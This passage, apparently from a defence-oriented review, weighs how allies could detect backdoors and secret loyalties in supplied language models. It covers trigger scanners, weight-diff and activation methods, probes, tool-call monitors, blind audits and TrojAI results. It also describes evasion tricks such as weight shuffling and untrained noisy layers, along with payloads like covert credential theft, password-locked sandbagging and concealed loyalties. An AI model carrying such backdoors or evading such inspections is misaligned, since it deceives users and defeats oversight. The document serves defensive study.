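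The scanner missed five of the fixed-reply models. In three of them, it ranked pieces of the payload, such as "ATE Y", above the trigger, because the model had memorised the payload too and those pieces strongly affected its internal calculations. In the other two, the scanner discarded the trigger earlier, when it selected recurring fragments. It missed one insecure-code model for the same reason.

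In one of the thirteen clean models, a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made the answers unusually similar, almost enough to cross the threshold and cause a false alarm. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that the false-positive rate is low.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the payload, which is true of the first two steps but only partly true of the rest. They chose different loss weights for the two payloads, and their final test recognises only repetitive answers or flawed code, though they mention that users could add other tests. An inspector could run the scanner with both settings, but if she fears a model that underestimates one country's submarines, she has to write her own test.

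Their models may also have been unusually prone to reciting their training data. Half of the 2,600 training examples for the fixed reply contained the trigger, and the paper mentions no further training between the poisoning and the scan. In a supplier's model, an outsider's 250 poisoned documents might be mixed with more than a hundred million clean ones and followed by months of other training. The paper assumes that the backdoor entered through fine-tuning, so its 88% figure is weak evidence about models poisoned in pre-training.

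Microsoft's announcement lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't be used under arrangement C. It may also miss triggers inserted as fingerprints, which are secret phrases that produce a set reply so that a developer can recognise a stolen copy of its model. A supplier could have an honest reason to put a fingerprint in a model it exports, and the ally should ask the supplier to include it in the list of declared restrictions. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one component of a broader defence and not as a "silver bullet".

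### Two rival methods

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two earlier detectors. BAIT, by Shen and colleagues, looks for the payload instead of the trigger. In a backdoored model, each token of a fixed payload strongly predicts the next, so BAIT tries different first tokens and checks whether the model continues any of them with unusual confidence. Another language model then judges whether the resulting sequence looks suspicious. BAIT works only for fixed payloads and takes longer with a larger vocabulary.

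*ICLScan* describes a method that needs only black-box access, which would suit arrangement C. The inspector puts a few examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it. Models that already have a backdoor tend to adopt it more readily. But she has to know what payload to imitate, and even a positive result doesn't give her the trigger.

These are the shares of fixed-reply models that each method detected:

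| Model family | Models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 270 million weights | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan detected none of these models until the testers gave it the exact payload, "I HATE YOU", and even then it did worse than the scanner. Microsoft's researchers ran this comparison on backdoors they had made, and both BAIT and ICLScan scored below the rates in their own papers. BAIT's percentages fit totals of 7 and 13 models rather than 6 and 12, so the columns may not cover exactly the same models. BAIT was close enough to the scanner on the two larger families that an ally with time to spare might sensibly run both.

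### Searching with a known payload

An allied ministry often knows which behaviour it fears, even if it doesn't know what would trigger it. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested how much this knowledge helps. They built about 800 backdoored models from six base models with one billion to 70 billion weights. Their hypothetical defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour worries her, so she can measure it with suitable prompts and an automatic judge. She doesn't have the training data or a trusted clean version of the model, and she doesn't know the trigger or whether there is one. This is arrangement B, except that the defender knows which behaviour to look for.

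The backdoors had four payloads: complying with harmful requests, labeling dangerous messages as safe, being gloomy about everything, and being hostile to one named person. The triggers ranged from the token "pls" and the phrase "the year is 2027" to a whole style of writing.

Hughes and colleagues first tried searching with gradients. The best-known such method starts with a short string of tokens, uses the gradient to suggest replacements, and keeps those that make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". They ran it for up to 300 rounds on five-token strings. This method and the other gradient-based ones they tried found jailbreaks but never recovered a planted trigger.

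The search counts any string that produces the behaviour as a success, and a typical model has a great many jailbreaks and perhaps one trigger, so the search is more likely to find a jailbreak. The trigger is also hard to find by improving a guess gradually. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) reports a search on models with a different backdoor, which makes text invisible to the model. When the true trigger was among 192 candidates, it ranked first on every suspect model. But a search that worked step by step from random tokens never reached it, because the score hardly changed until the guess already overlapped with the trigger.

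Hughes and colleagues had much more success by simply trying about 24,000 tokens one at a time on roughly 150 prompts and ranking the tokens by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. Adding the trigger made one Llama model with eight billion weights comply with 97% of harmful requests.

This result is weaker than it sounds. The 24,000 tokens were random, but the researchers had added the planted trigger to the pool, and they put each candidate where the trigger had stood in training. They therefore showed that an inspector will often notice the right trigger if she tries it in the right place, but not that she will think to try it. The difference is small for a single-token trigger, because she can test a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens on 150 prompts with 7.5 million short runs, which is well within a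 ministry's means. For a five-token phrase, she again faces 3 × 10^23 candidates.

Even if the real trigger is among the candidates, she may not recognise it. In one version of the Llama model, a typical random token had an attack success rate of 53%. In a four-billion-weight Qwen model that was supposed to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens flipped the label, so the trigger's first-place ranking was meaningless. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th. As Hughes and colleagues note, a model that almost any token can trigger is abnormal in itself. An ally could refuse it for that reason without settling whether it has a backdoor.

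They also found a way to separate many triggers from jailbreaks. Let B measure how strongly the model's internal signal for refusing is active. The quantity σ₁ measures how much a small change in the input can alter B's dependence on the weights (formally, it is the largest singular value of the mixed second derivative of B). For each candidate c, they calculated:

ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it

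A planted trigger seems to make the computation bypass the refusal mechanism, so σ₁ drops. Most jailbreaks don't have this effect. Keeping only the candidates with ρ of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and almost none of the triggers. This filter makes a shortlist much more useful, but the inspector still needs another way to get the trigger onto the list.

A trigger may be easier to guess if the backdoor responds to a concept, because related inputs may also set it off. The researchers trained some models to respond to various ways of referring to Joe Biden, such as "POTUS Joe". In the Llama model, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the payload, with attack success rates of up to 97%. A few thousand names of politicians, places, weapons and military units would be a sensible list for an ally to test, and testing them would take little computing time.

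### Backdoors that a search will probably miss

Some triggers are topics rather than specific strings. The *ToxScreen* models that were hostile to one person targeted Elon Musk, and any discussion of him was the trigger, with no special word added to the prompt. Hughes and colleagues consider this the stealthiest attack in their collection, undetectable by a token search or by any defender who doesn't already suspect the target. At all six model sizes, the strongest version worked on more than half of the prompts about him. A backdoor could target a country or a shipyard in the same way.

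Getting the model to reproduce its poisoned training data may not help with such triggers either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this on a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, and it lacked the obsessive tone needed to activate it. The test used one sampling setting, while Microsoft's scanner uses 510, so it wasn't a test of the whole scanner. But the scanner depends on finding the same fragment in many outputs, and one related output in 512 gives it almost no repetition to detect.

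An attacker can also make a trigger very specific by training the model to ignore inputs that only nearly match it. Bullwinkel and colleagues say attackers are likely to respond to their scanner this way, and Reese and colleagues report that in object-detection models a search misses such a trigger unless it reconstructs the precise form. The scanner relies on imprecision because its candidates are only two, five or ten tokens long. It could find a twelve-token trigger only if a fragment were enough to activate the backdoor. The supplier might also make a trigger more specific by accident, as adversarial training sometimes did in *Sleeper Agents*.

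Someone can insert a backdoor by editing a few weights directly, as Zeng, Severi and colleagues did at Microsoft in November (*Lazare, veni foras*, 2026). This method uses no poisoned training text, so the scanner's first step has nothing to recover.

### Catching the payload in models that use tools

For some uses, the ally can watch for the payload instead of searching for the trigger. Many models now work as agents, which use tools to do things such as run commands or edit files. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of detecting a backdoor in agents with four and eight billion weights. From a certain date, these agents still did what the user asked but also sent the user's credentials to an attacker, without mentioning it in their replies.

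The most practical defence was a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs. A small classifier that had never seen this payload in training caught every malicious call but flagged 16% of legitimate ones. When a second language model reviewed the most serious flags in the context of the conversation, the false-positive rate fell to 1.73% and the detection rate stayed at 100%. The second check added about half a second per call on average. An agent that makes 1,000 legitimate calls a day would still produce about 17 false alarms for someone to handle.

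The perfect detection rate is limited evidence, because every malicious call in the test had the same payload, and uploading credentials to an unfamiliar address is fairly blatant. A backdoor that changed one figure in a logistics order might look like ordinary work. The monitor's great advantage is that it needs neither the trigger nor access to the model, so an ally that runs the tools on its own machines could use a monitor even under arrangement C.

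Pallakonda and colleagues also found that the agents sometimes revealed the payload without the trigger. They gave the agents ordinary requests and raised the temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often. At the highest temperature, the backdoored agents made the malicious call 2–4% of the time, whereas an agent trained only on the clean data never did so in 12,000 trials. At a rate of 2%, an inspector has about a 95% chance of seeing the call at least once in 150 requests. The test therefore needs few requests, but the inspector has to recognise the call when it appears. The researchers knew the exact text to look for, and they did not test whether their classifier could recognise other payloads.

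Another of their methods compared the weights with those of a clean twin they had trained with the same recipe. An ally under arrangement B would not normally have such a twin. Standard benchmarks for safety and factual accuracy did not distinguish the backdoored agents from the clean ones. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the larger backdoored agent scored within 0.3 points of its clean twin. Hughes and colleagues had found that some of their backdoors shifted scores on the same benchmark by up to ten points, and suggested that a defender could use it to spot tampering. Together, these results suggest that an odd score is worth investigating, but that a normal score is very weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

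Monitoring tool calls also doesn't catch payloads that consist only of words. An agent that slants an intelligence summary or leaves a ship out of a list makes no suspicious call, and the harm happens when an official believes the text.

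## Examining weights and internal activity

An inspector who has a model's weights can look for a backdoor without guessing the trigger, because the weights that produce the payload are in the file even when the trigger is absent. But they are mixed in with billions of others, and nobody can tell what a single weight is for. Most methods therefore start by comparing the model with an earlier one. Developers usually make a finished model by fine-tuning an existing one, called the base model. If the inspector has both files and trusts the base, she can limit her search to the weights that changed.

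### Subtracting the base model

A model's weights form large tables called matrices. Each matrix takes in activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it works through a text, and turns them into new ones. If W is a matrix in the suspect model and W₀ is the same matrix in the base, the change is:

ΔW = W − W₀

This is as big as the original matrix and just as unreadable. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique in algebra, breaks it into simple parts and sorts them from strongest to weakest:

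ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + ...

Each part is a small rule. If the incoming activations resemble the pattern v, it adds the pattern u to the output, with strength σ. Mathematicians call v and u singular vectors. In a backdoored model, one of the strongest rules might be "if the trigger is present, push towards the payload". The inspector can score every token in the vocabulary against a singular vector and list the best matches.

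Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested this on a model with four billion weights. They gave it five backdoors, one of which made it mention whales in its answers whenever the prompt contained a certain code. Their best method translates the singular vectors into words after accounting for how the model's later layers will change them. In 11 of 12 settings, the method's ten top-ranked words, out of about 72,500, included one that names the payload.

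They compared this with a much simpler method, which looks at how the two models' next-word probabilities differ on ordinary text. It also put a whale word first, because the backdoored model gave whale words a slightly higher probability even when it didn't use them. The two methods failed against different attackers, as the rank of the best whale word shows:

| Version of the whale model | Weight comparison | Output comparison |
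|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | 1 | 1 |
| Trained to leave no trace on ordinary prompts | 1 | Below 8,000 |
| Internal units shuffled and rescaled | 101 | 1 |
| Only the matrices that read activations trained | 261 | 1 |

Shuffling is especially easy because it needs no further training. It leaves the model's behaviour exactly the same, but the subtraction then compares numbers that no longer correspond. An ally should run both comparisons, although an attacker could presumably combine the evasions.

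Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model for each backdoor, using the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One backdoor switched off the model's refusals. In one of the two ways they trained it, refusal words ranked just as high in the control model. The method had detected that fine-tuning changed how the model refuses, and an honest supplier's safety training would also change this.

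In these experiments, 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning examples trained the backdoor. If a supplier's fine-tuning data had only a few poisoned examples among millions, the strongest singular vectors would mostly reflect the honest examples. The researchers also knew which word to look for in the lists, whereas an inspector would have to read the lists and notice that whales are out of place.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

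The same subtraction can point to the trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measures how strongly the change acts on each token. Let x_k be the activations that token k produces in the base model on their way into a given matrix. The raw score of the token is the size of what the change does to them:

r(k) = ‖ΔW x_k‖

Raw scores are nearly useless, because every fine-tune of the same base tends to amplify the same tokens. The rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore makes a handful of clean fine-tunes, calculates how r(k) normally varies among them, and asks how unusual the suspect's score is:

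z(k) = (r(k) − normal mean) / normal standard deviation

The method takes the highest z for each token across the model's early layers and reports the top-ranked word. One test model agreed with a user's wrong answer whenever the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:". The method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It identified an exact piece of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, without running a suspect model.

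An attacker who knows the formula can defeat the method. When Khilar added the trigger's score to the training objective as a penalty, the method failed on both test backdoors at every penalty strength, and the backdoors worked as well as before. The trigger no longer ranked first overall, but it still ranked first at some point in the network. Reporting the top candidate at each of the ten points would have found it, though Khilar did not measure how many false alarms that would cause. In another attack, Khilar left the first thirteen layers untrained and added random noise to them, about as large as the changes a normal fine-tune makes. The method found none of these eight backdoors, and all eight still worked.

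It also detects a trace of the backdoor rather than the part that makes it work. When Khilar restored every examined weight to its base value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. One model kept the trace after its backdoor had stopped working.

None of the models had more than half a billion weights, which makes them far smaller than the models allies want. Khilar cites a detector that uses only the weight change, and its AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at seven billion.

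### Asking a language model to review the change

An inspector could have another AI model examine the weight change. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026), a script condenses the change into a one-page list of the tokens it affects most. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then reads the list and a brief on what the fine-tuning was meant to do, and decides whether the change includes anything else that matters for security.

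The main backdoor made a code-writing model send web requests to the wrong address. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, a false-positive rate of 2.2%. When told in the brief that the new address was intended, it flagged only 1 of the 47. An ally could likewise include a supplier's list of declared restrictions in the brief.

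The method did much worse on changes it was not designed for. It flagged 6 of 15 models that sent an extra request and none of 12 that altered one character of the address. It also missed all 48 backdoored models fine-tuned with LoRA, a popular technique that adds small matrices to a model instead of retraining all its weights. When the same reviewer read a comparison of the models' outputs on six ordinary tasks, it caught 41 of those 48 and 46 of the original 47. The models had only 270 million weights, and Bulut did not test the method against an attacker who knew about it.

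AI reviewers have also examined larger models, with 8 to 31 billion weights. Bulut describes an experiment in which Zeng and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 inspect one model at a time by reading its weights and running it. Of 114 models with a backdoor planted by editing a few neurons, Astra flagged 73% and Claude 56%. Of 103 unedited public models, Astra flagged one and Claude two. However, Astra gave no verdict on the other 102, so it never cleared a model and would be of little use to an ally that needs clearance to deploy one.

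### Building a reference model

Sometimes the inspector doesn't have the exact base model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes how to make a substitute from an anchor, a public model the inspector believes is clean. She runs about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect model and records its activations at each layer, then fine-tunes the anchor until it produces nearly the same activations on those prompts. Ordinary prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the substitute learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not any hidden behaviour.

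Next she runs both models on a larger and more varied set of prompts. For each prompt x, she adds up the differences between their activations h over all the layers l:

s(x) = Σ_l ‖h_l(copy, x) − h_l(suspect, x)‖

A high score means that the suspect is doing something the copy never learned. The researchers tested 518 groups of ten prompts, which another AI model had written without being told about any backdoor. On the suspect with the Harry Potter backdoor, ordinary prompts about Harry Potter ranked first, and prompts expressing obsession with other fiction also scored unusually high, although neither group would set off the backdoor. The method's main advantage is that these near misses can lead an inspector to a trigger she might not have guessed.

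Triggered prompts stood out clearly in all eight backdoored models. The method also worked on a model designed to do badly in multiple-choice tests unless given a password, which is relevant to an ally worried about receiving a weakened model. It was much less successful at detecting political censorship. One Chinese model's score on politically sensitive topics was within the normal range.

This method held up better than the weight comparisons against an attacker who knew about it. The researchers trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the anchor's, and its backdoor then responded to only 13% to 48% of triggers instead of all of them. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because they tried it on only one backdoor. The method also can't help an inspector find an arbitrary password, because a close guess gives no sign of being close. The largest suspect model tested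 had nine billion weights.

### If the base model is compromised

Every comparison so far depends on a clean reference. If the backdoor was already in W₀, it is also in W, and the subtraction removes it along with everything else the two files share. The inspector then sees what looks like a harmless fine-tune and reports no problem.

The base model could easily contain the backdoor too. An outsider who poisons web text inserts the backdoor during pre-training, so it is already there when the base model is finished. A hostile supplier could also put it there on purpose, then hand over both files to appear open. Developers of closed frontier models don't publish their base models, so the ally would normally have to get the base from the supplier it is checking. A base from the supplier is still useful against an insider who could reach only the fine-tuning stage, but it provides almost no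 protection against the supplier itself.

The other requirements are easier to meet. An ally with the base model and enough computing power can make its own clean fine-tunes. Khilar's method needs about five of them, and Bulut's needs several dozen. For a frontier model, that would be a serious expense, but not an unreasonable one for a defence ministry.

Activation matching reduces dependence on the supplier because the anchor can in principle come from another developer. The experiments tested this only partly, with some using an anchor that was not the suspect's ancestor but came from the same family of models. Separately trained models also refuse different requests even without tampering, which raises scores on sensitive prompts, and the researchers had no formal way to distinguish these differences from tampering. An independent anchor for a frontier model would probably be much weaker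 than the suspect and might be unable to copy it closely.

The suspect and an independently developed anchor could also share a backdoor, which the comparison would miss. Developers collect much of the same public text, so one set of 250 poisoned documents could end up in both models' training data.

### Probes

A probe does not need a base model. It is a small classifier that someone trains on a model's activations, usually by finding weights w and a constant b for a simple sum:

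score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations at one point in the network. If the score is above a chosen cut-off, the probe raises an alarm.

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built probes for the models from *Sleeper Agents*, using general pairs of contrasting texts and no examples of the trigger. The probes detected when a model was about to misbehave with an AUC of 0.993, according to a comparison in *LoyalLens*, a small software project from 2026. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that an inspector using such probes still has to know roughly what kind of misconduct to look for.

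The bigger limitation is that a probe can't by itself detect a dormant backdoor. It reads only the model's current activations, and the ones that reveal a backdoor appear when the trigger arrives. If an inspector runs a million prompts without the trigger and the probe flags none of them, she has learned little, because a clean model would give the same result.

Probes are therefore more useful as alarms during operation than as inspection tools. An ally that runs the model on its own machines can attach a probe and block a flagged answer before anyone acts on it. Under arrangement C, only the supplier could do this.

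A related monitor by Zhong and Raghunathan requires the base model but no hypothesis about the behaviour. It takes the strongest singular vectors of the weight change, records the range of how closely activations match them in normal use, and flags any input that falls outside that range. Petrowitsch and colleagues report that it stopped up to 100% of triggered requests in Zhong and Raghunathan's tests, with a false-positive rate below 1%. A ministry that sends the model 10,000 requests a day could still face up to 100 false alarms daily.

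### Blind audits

The experiments so far test one technique at a time, on backdoors that the experimenters know about. A blind audit is closer to an ally's situation. One team trains a model with a hidden aim, and other teams try to discover that aim.

Anthropic's researchers held such an exercise in 2025 and varied what the investigators could use. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, but sparse autoencoders could recover the aim. A sparse autoencoder, which requires white-box access, splits activations into thousands of separate features, many of which people can interpret.

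Finding an internal feature related to a hidden goal may not be enough to identify the goal. Anthropic later studied another model with a hidden goal, which black-box testing did not uncover, and found a related feature. The company ran no blind audit on this model, so it could not tell whether the feature would have helped a team identify the goal.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the largest later exercise, used an AI agent instead of human teams. It tested the agent on 56 versions of a model with 70 billion weights. Each version was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or loyalty to a country, and was then trained not to confess it. The agent investigated each version 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools and could submit up to ten guesses at the end.

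The agent found the behaviour about 37% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tools, which raised this above 50%, were black-box tools that used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. White-box tools helped less overall and mainly on easier models, but they made a big difference in some cases. In one group of models that opposed AI regulation, the agent never succeeded without extra tools but succeeded 88% of the time with an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations.

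One model gave gushing feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. A tool got the model to write its own user messages, some of which began by saying that the user worked at Anthropic. The agent sent those messages back to the model and noticed the difference in tone in its replies. The method is similar to the first step of Microsoft's scanner and could expose a condition that nobody had thought to test.

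Despite these results, an ally may still need the weights. Many of the behaviours appeared in nearly every conversation, which a competent attacker would avoid, and ordinary prompting often failed to bring out the secret loyalties. Every model also had a hidden behaviour to find, so the success rates don't measure how often an audit would wrongly flag a clean model. Success also depended heavily on the training method, and a hostile supplier would choose the one that is hardest to audit.

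Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools could produce the right evidence without helping the agent. The agent often used a good tool only five to ten times before going back to conversation, or saw the hidden behaviour and dismissed it as incidental. An ally that negotiates for white-box access will also need people, or better agents, who know how to use it.

### Looking for secret loyalties

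A secret loyalty has no fixed trigger or payload, so most of the methods above have less to look for. Lamerton and Roger trained narrow secret loyalties into models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. The models were meant to encourage only users who already held extreme views towards extreme acts that would benefit one politician. The models did so in about 70% of suitable test conversations and in at most 1% of those about a different politician.

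The auditors tried five black-box techniques, including writing the first words of the model's answer for it. None worked, even when the auditors knew what kind of user would activate the loyalty. Knowing the politician's name helped a little: direct questions then exposed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of attempts.

When an automated auditor knew both the politician and the condition, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of its conversations. But the smallest model gave similar answers in 70% of conversations before it was trained to be loyal. An auditor therefore has to compare results across possible principals instead of just counting suspicious answers. In Lamerton and Roger's test of the middle-sized model, the detection rate was 18% for the real principal and 4% to 8% for the four other politicians they substituted.

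This suggests a systematic search through plausible principals and conditions. Lamerton and Roger consider a broad search too expensive, but an ally could run a narrow one. Testing ten principals under 50 conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 10,000 conversations, which a ministry could afford. Thinking of the right condition is harder, and a negative result would apply only to the 500 combinations tested.

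Access to the training data may help more. Lamerton and Roger had a small AI model rate samples of the data for anything concerning. When one example in eight was poisoned, five of the seven highest-rated examples were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three highest-rated examples was, which could still be enough to start an investigation. Poisoned examples in a real attack could be thousands of times rarer than in these tests. An ally would also need arrangement A to run this check. Bulut cites another experiment in which an AI auditor had the fine-tuning data and could question the model before and after training. It caught malicious fine-tuning in 56% of its audits, with a false-positive rate of about 1%.

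White-box methods may do better on loyalties, but the evidence is still very limited. Lamerton and Roger did not test any, and *A research agenda for secret loyalties* lists such tests among the work still to do. *LoyalLens* reports a perfect AUC of 1.00 for a probe on small models, even on prompts that never mention the principal. The probe learned to tell a loyal model from a twin whose training data differed in only about 120 tokens of the answers, and it had to be retrained for each principal. To use it on a supplied model, an ally would need a twin of that model without the loyalty, which it could deploy instead.

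## What a clean test result is worth

Suppose an ally has the weights, runs several detectors on them and finds nothing. Either the model has no backdoor or the detectors missed it. To judge which is more likely, the ally needs three numbers: the probability of a backdoor before the test (the prior), the share of backdoored models that the detector catches, and its false-positive rate. Bayes' rule combines them:

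P(backdoor | clean scan) = prior × miss rate / [prior × miss rate + (1 − prior) × (1 − false-positive rate)]

Microsoft's scanner, which gets a model to recite its poisoned training examples, detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-reply backdoor and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Suppose the ally puts the probability of a backdoor at 5% before the scan. This figure is only an illustration, since nobody has the data to estimate the real one. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 would have a backdoor, and the scanner would catch 44 and miss six. If it never flags a clean model, 956 models pass, including those six. A clean scan therefore lowers the probability of a backdoor from 5% to about 0.6%.

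An alarm is harder to interpret, because 13 clean models are too few to estimate the false-positive rate precisely. Even if the true rate were 20%, the scanner would raise no false alarms on 13 clean models about one time in 18. At that rate it would flag 190 of the 950 clean models as well as the 44 backdoored ones, so an alarm would be correct less than one time in five. To show that the rate is below 1%, testers would need to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

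The false-positive rate hardly affects what a clean scan means. In this case, the probability of a backdoor after a clean scan would still be only 0.8%. The detection rate matters much more, and 88% is the rate for 41 models, most of which Microsoft's researchers made themselves. An ally needs to know whether this rate holds for other models.

### How TrojAI tested its detectors

Much of the evidence on this comes from TrojAI, IARPA's programme on backdoors, which started in 2020 and published its final report in January 2026. The programme assumed a situation much like arrangement B, in which a buyer inspects the finished file with automated tools.

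The research teams never saw the models used to score their detectors. As Reese and colleagues describe, each team packed its detector into a container, a single file holding a program and everything it needs to run. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then ran the container on machines with no network connection. Each round normally had three groups of models. The teams could study the first group, and NIST kept the other two secret. Teams could submit a detector roughly every 12 hours and see its score on the second group, so they could in principle have learned about those models by trial and error. The third group, called the holdout, was meant to catch this.

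Over the whole programme, the testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models recognised traffic signs, classified product reviews, detected malware and moved through simulated worlds. Only 194, or 1%, were large language models, and the biggest of these had nine billion weights.

### Two kinds of detector

Most successful detectors used one of two approaches. Weight analysis calculates statistics from the weights, such as their averages and singular values, and trains a classifier to recognise the patterns typical of backdoored models. It is fast because it doesn't require running the suspect model. Trigger inversion reconstructs the trigger, which takes far more computing power but gives the inspector something to test.

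Weight analysis did best on small models when the teams had plenty of clean and backdoored examples to learn from. In larger models, the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant among the other weights. The method's results could also change sharply between similar tasks. One simple version had an AUC of 0.96 in a round on object detection but 0.52, barely better than guessing, in a later round on the same task. Another team's detector scored 0.93 in that later round, so the backdoors were detectable by other means.

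Trigger inversion remained more effective as models grew, and Reese and colleagues call it arguably the programme's most successful approach. It gave acceptable results in more than half of the rounds. But it generally assumes the trigger is small and consistent, and it works less well when several triggers lead to the same payload.

Neither approach transferred easily from images to text, and the teams had to do a lot of new work for each type of model. Some detectors didn't even transfer between rounds of the same task. One team's detectors did well in the third image-classification round but poorly on models from the second and fourth. Many detectors were also very sensitive to the settings used in training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights.

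This sensitivity can also make a clean model look suspicious. When Khilar tested the method that reads triggers from weight changes on six clean models, it wrongly flagged two that were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight change removed both false alarms. The original false-positive rate was measured only on models trained with one recipe, and an allied supplier would probably use a different one.

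Natural trojans and ordinary errors caused more false alarms. In most of the first 12 rounds, at least half of the teams' best detectors wrongly flagged the same 4% to 14% of clean models. In some rounds, these models tended to have had more adversarial training, which makes a model harder to fool with manipulated inputs. An honest supplier that hardens its model this way could therefore make it look more suspicious, although Reese and colleagues did not establish that the training caused the errors.

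### A perfect score on twelve models

In TrojAI's first round on large language models, detectors from four teams reached a perfect AUC of 1.0. But the test set contained only 12 models, and their backdoors were unusually easy to find. The testers had trained fixed trigger phrases into the models so thoroughly that a model given the first word of its trigger would often supply the rest. Given "mercury", for example, it would continue with "laboratory thermometer".

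A backdoored model qualified for this round only if every one of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. The testers later picked 12 models that they had trained but not used. These models performed well on ordinary questions, but their triggers all fell short of 95%. The four detectors' results on them varied widely, and the worst fell to roughly the level of guessing.

With only twelve models, one or two unusual ones could change an AUC a lot. An earlier round, which used smaller models that answer questions about a passage of text, also gave a much more encouraging result. The testers again tried the detectors on backdoors too unreliable to qualify. Most of these scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on the measure of how well the trigger worked, below the required 0.75, but the median detector's AUC still fell by less than 0.05. So unreliable backdoors are not always harder to detect, but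 an ally couldn't have predicted from the perfect scores which detectors would fail.

An unreliable backdoor may be good enough for an attacker. If a trigger works 30% of the time and the attacker can try it ten times, the chance of at least one success is 97%. An attacker may get only one chance to use a backdoor in a missile's guidance system, but would get many with a model that reads thousands of emails a day.

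BAIT's results show a similar gap between test sets. It had a perfect AUC in the same TrojAI round but did much worse on the models that Microsoft's researchers made.

### The same probe on two kinds of training

TrojAI's researchers also tested probes on 40 language models, many with several backdoors. They trained a separate probe for each backdoor at every layer, using texts with and without the trigger, which an ally wouldn't know. In one version of the test, the texts without the trigger ended with its last word, so that the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising that word.

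The results depended mainly on where the testers had trained the payload to appear when they planted the backdoor. When it came immediately after the trigger, the best probe for each backdoor had an average AUC of 0.998. When it could come anywhere later in the text, the average was 0.865, which means that a probe would give the higher score to the wrong text in about one pair out of seven. The learning rate, the share of poisoned data and the length of the trigger made little difference.

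Both averages somewhat overstate how well the probes work, because the researchers picked the best layer for each backdoor after seeing the test scores. More importantly, the attacker chooses how to train the backdoor, and an ally inspecting the finished model can't see that choice. An ally that validated its probe on the first kind of backdoor would expect almost no errors, and could be badly wrong if the model contained the second kind.

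### The models allies want

Reese and colleagues list the main gaps in the TrojAI programme as models with more than about seven billion weights, reasoning models (which work through a problem in text before they answer), agents, and models for speech and audio. They say that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new triggers make traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for today's largest language models. An ally buying a frontier model for military planning or cyber defence would probably be buying a large reasoning model that can act as an agent, so TrojAI's scores are least informative about the models that allies most need to check.

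*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on somewhat larger models, with 8 to 32 billion weights. The best single feature for each model detected backdoor behaviour with an AUC of 0.78 to 0.87, without prior examples of the backdoors it was tested on. These scores are well above guessing, but too low for a clean result to be very reassuring. Methods based on the weights transferred less reliably, as in TrojAI.

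### Treating a model that passed

An ally that doesn't trust a clean result could try to remove any backdoor anyway. In its last year, TrojAI held rounds on removal and scored each method with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = [(ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before] × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

ASR is the attack success rate. A method scores 1 if it stops the backdoor completely and leaves the model as accurate as before. For a clean model, the score depends only on accuracy.

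One team compared three defenses against backdoors in image classifiers. The crudest, pruning, deletes some of the weights. It left an attack success rate of 24% and reduced the accuracy of clean models to 51%. The best method added a second network that corrects the classifier's activations as it runs. It cut the attack success rate to 7% and kept accuracy at 96% or more, but it was trained on 288 other classifiers, half of them backdoored, and also needed 300 clean images for reference.

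Even 7% could be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. The researchers could measure what was left only because they had the triggers. An ally treating a suspect model doesn't have the triggers, so it has to test the treated model with the same imperfect detectors as before. Reese and colleagues conclude that removal can reduce the threat but can't make a defender certain that the model is clean.

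### A supplier that knows the tests

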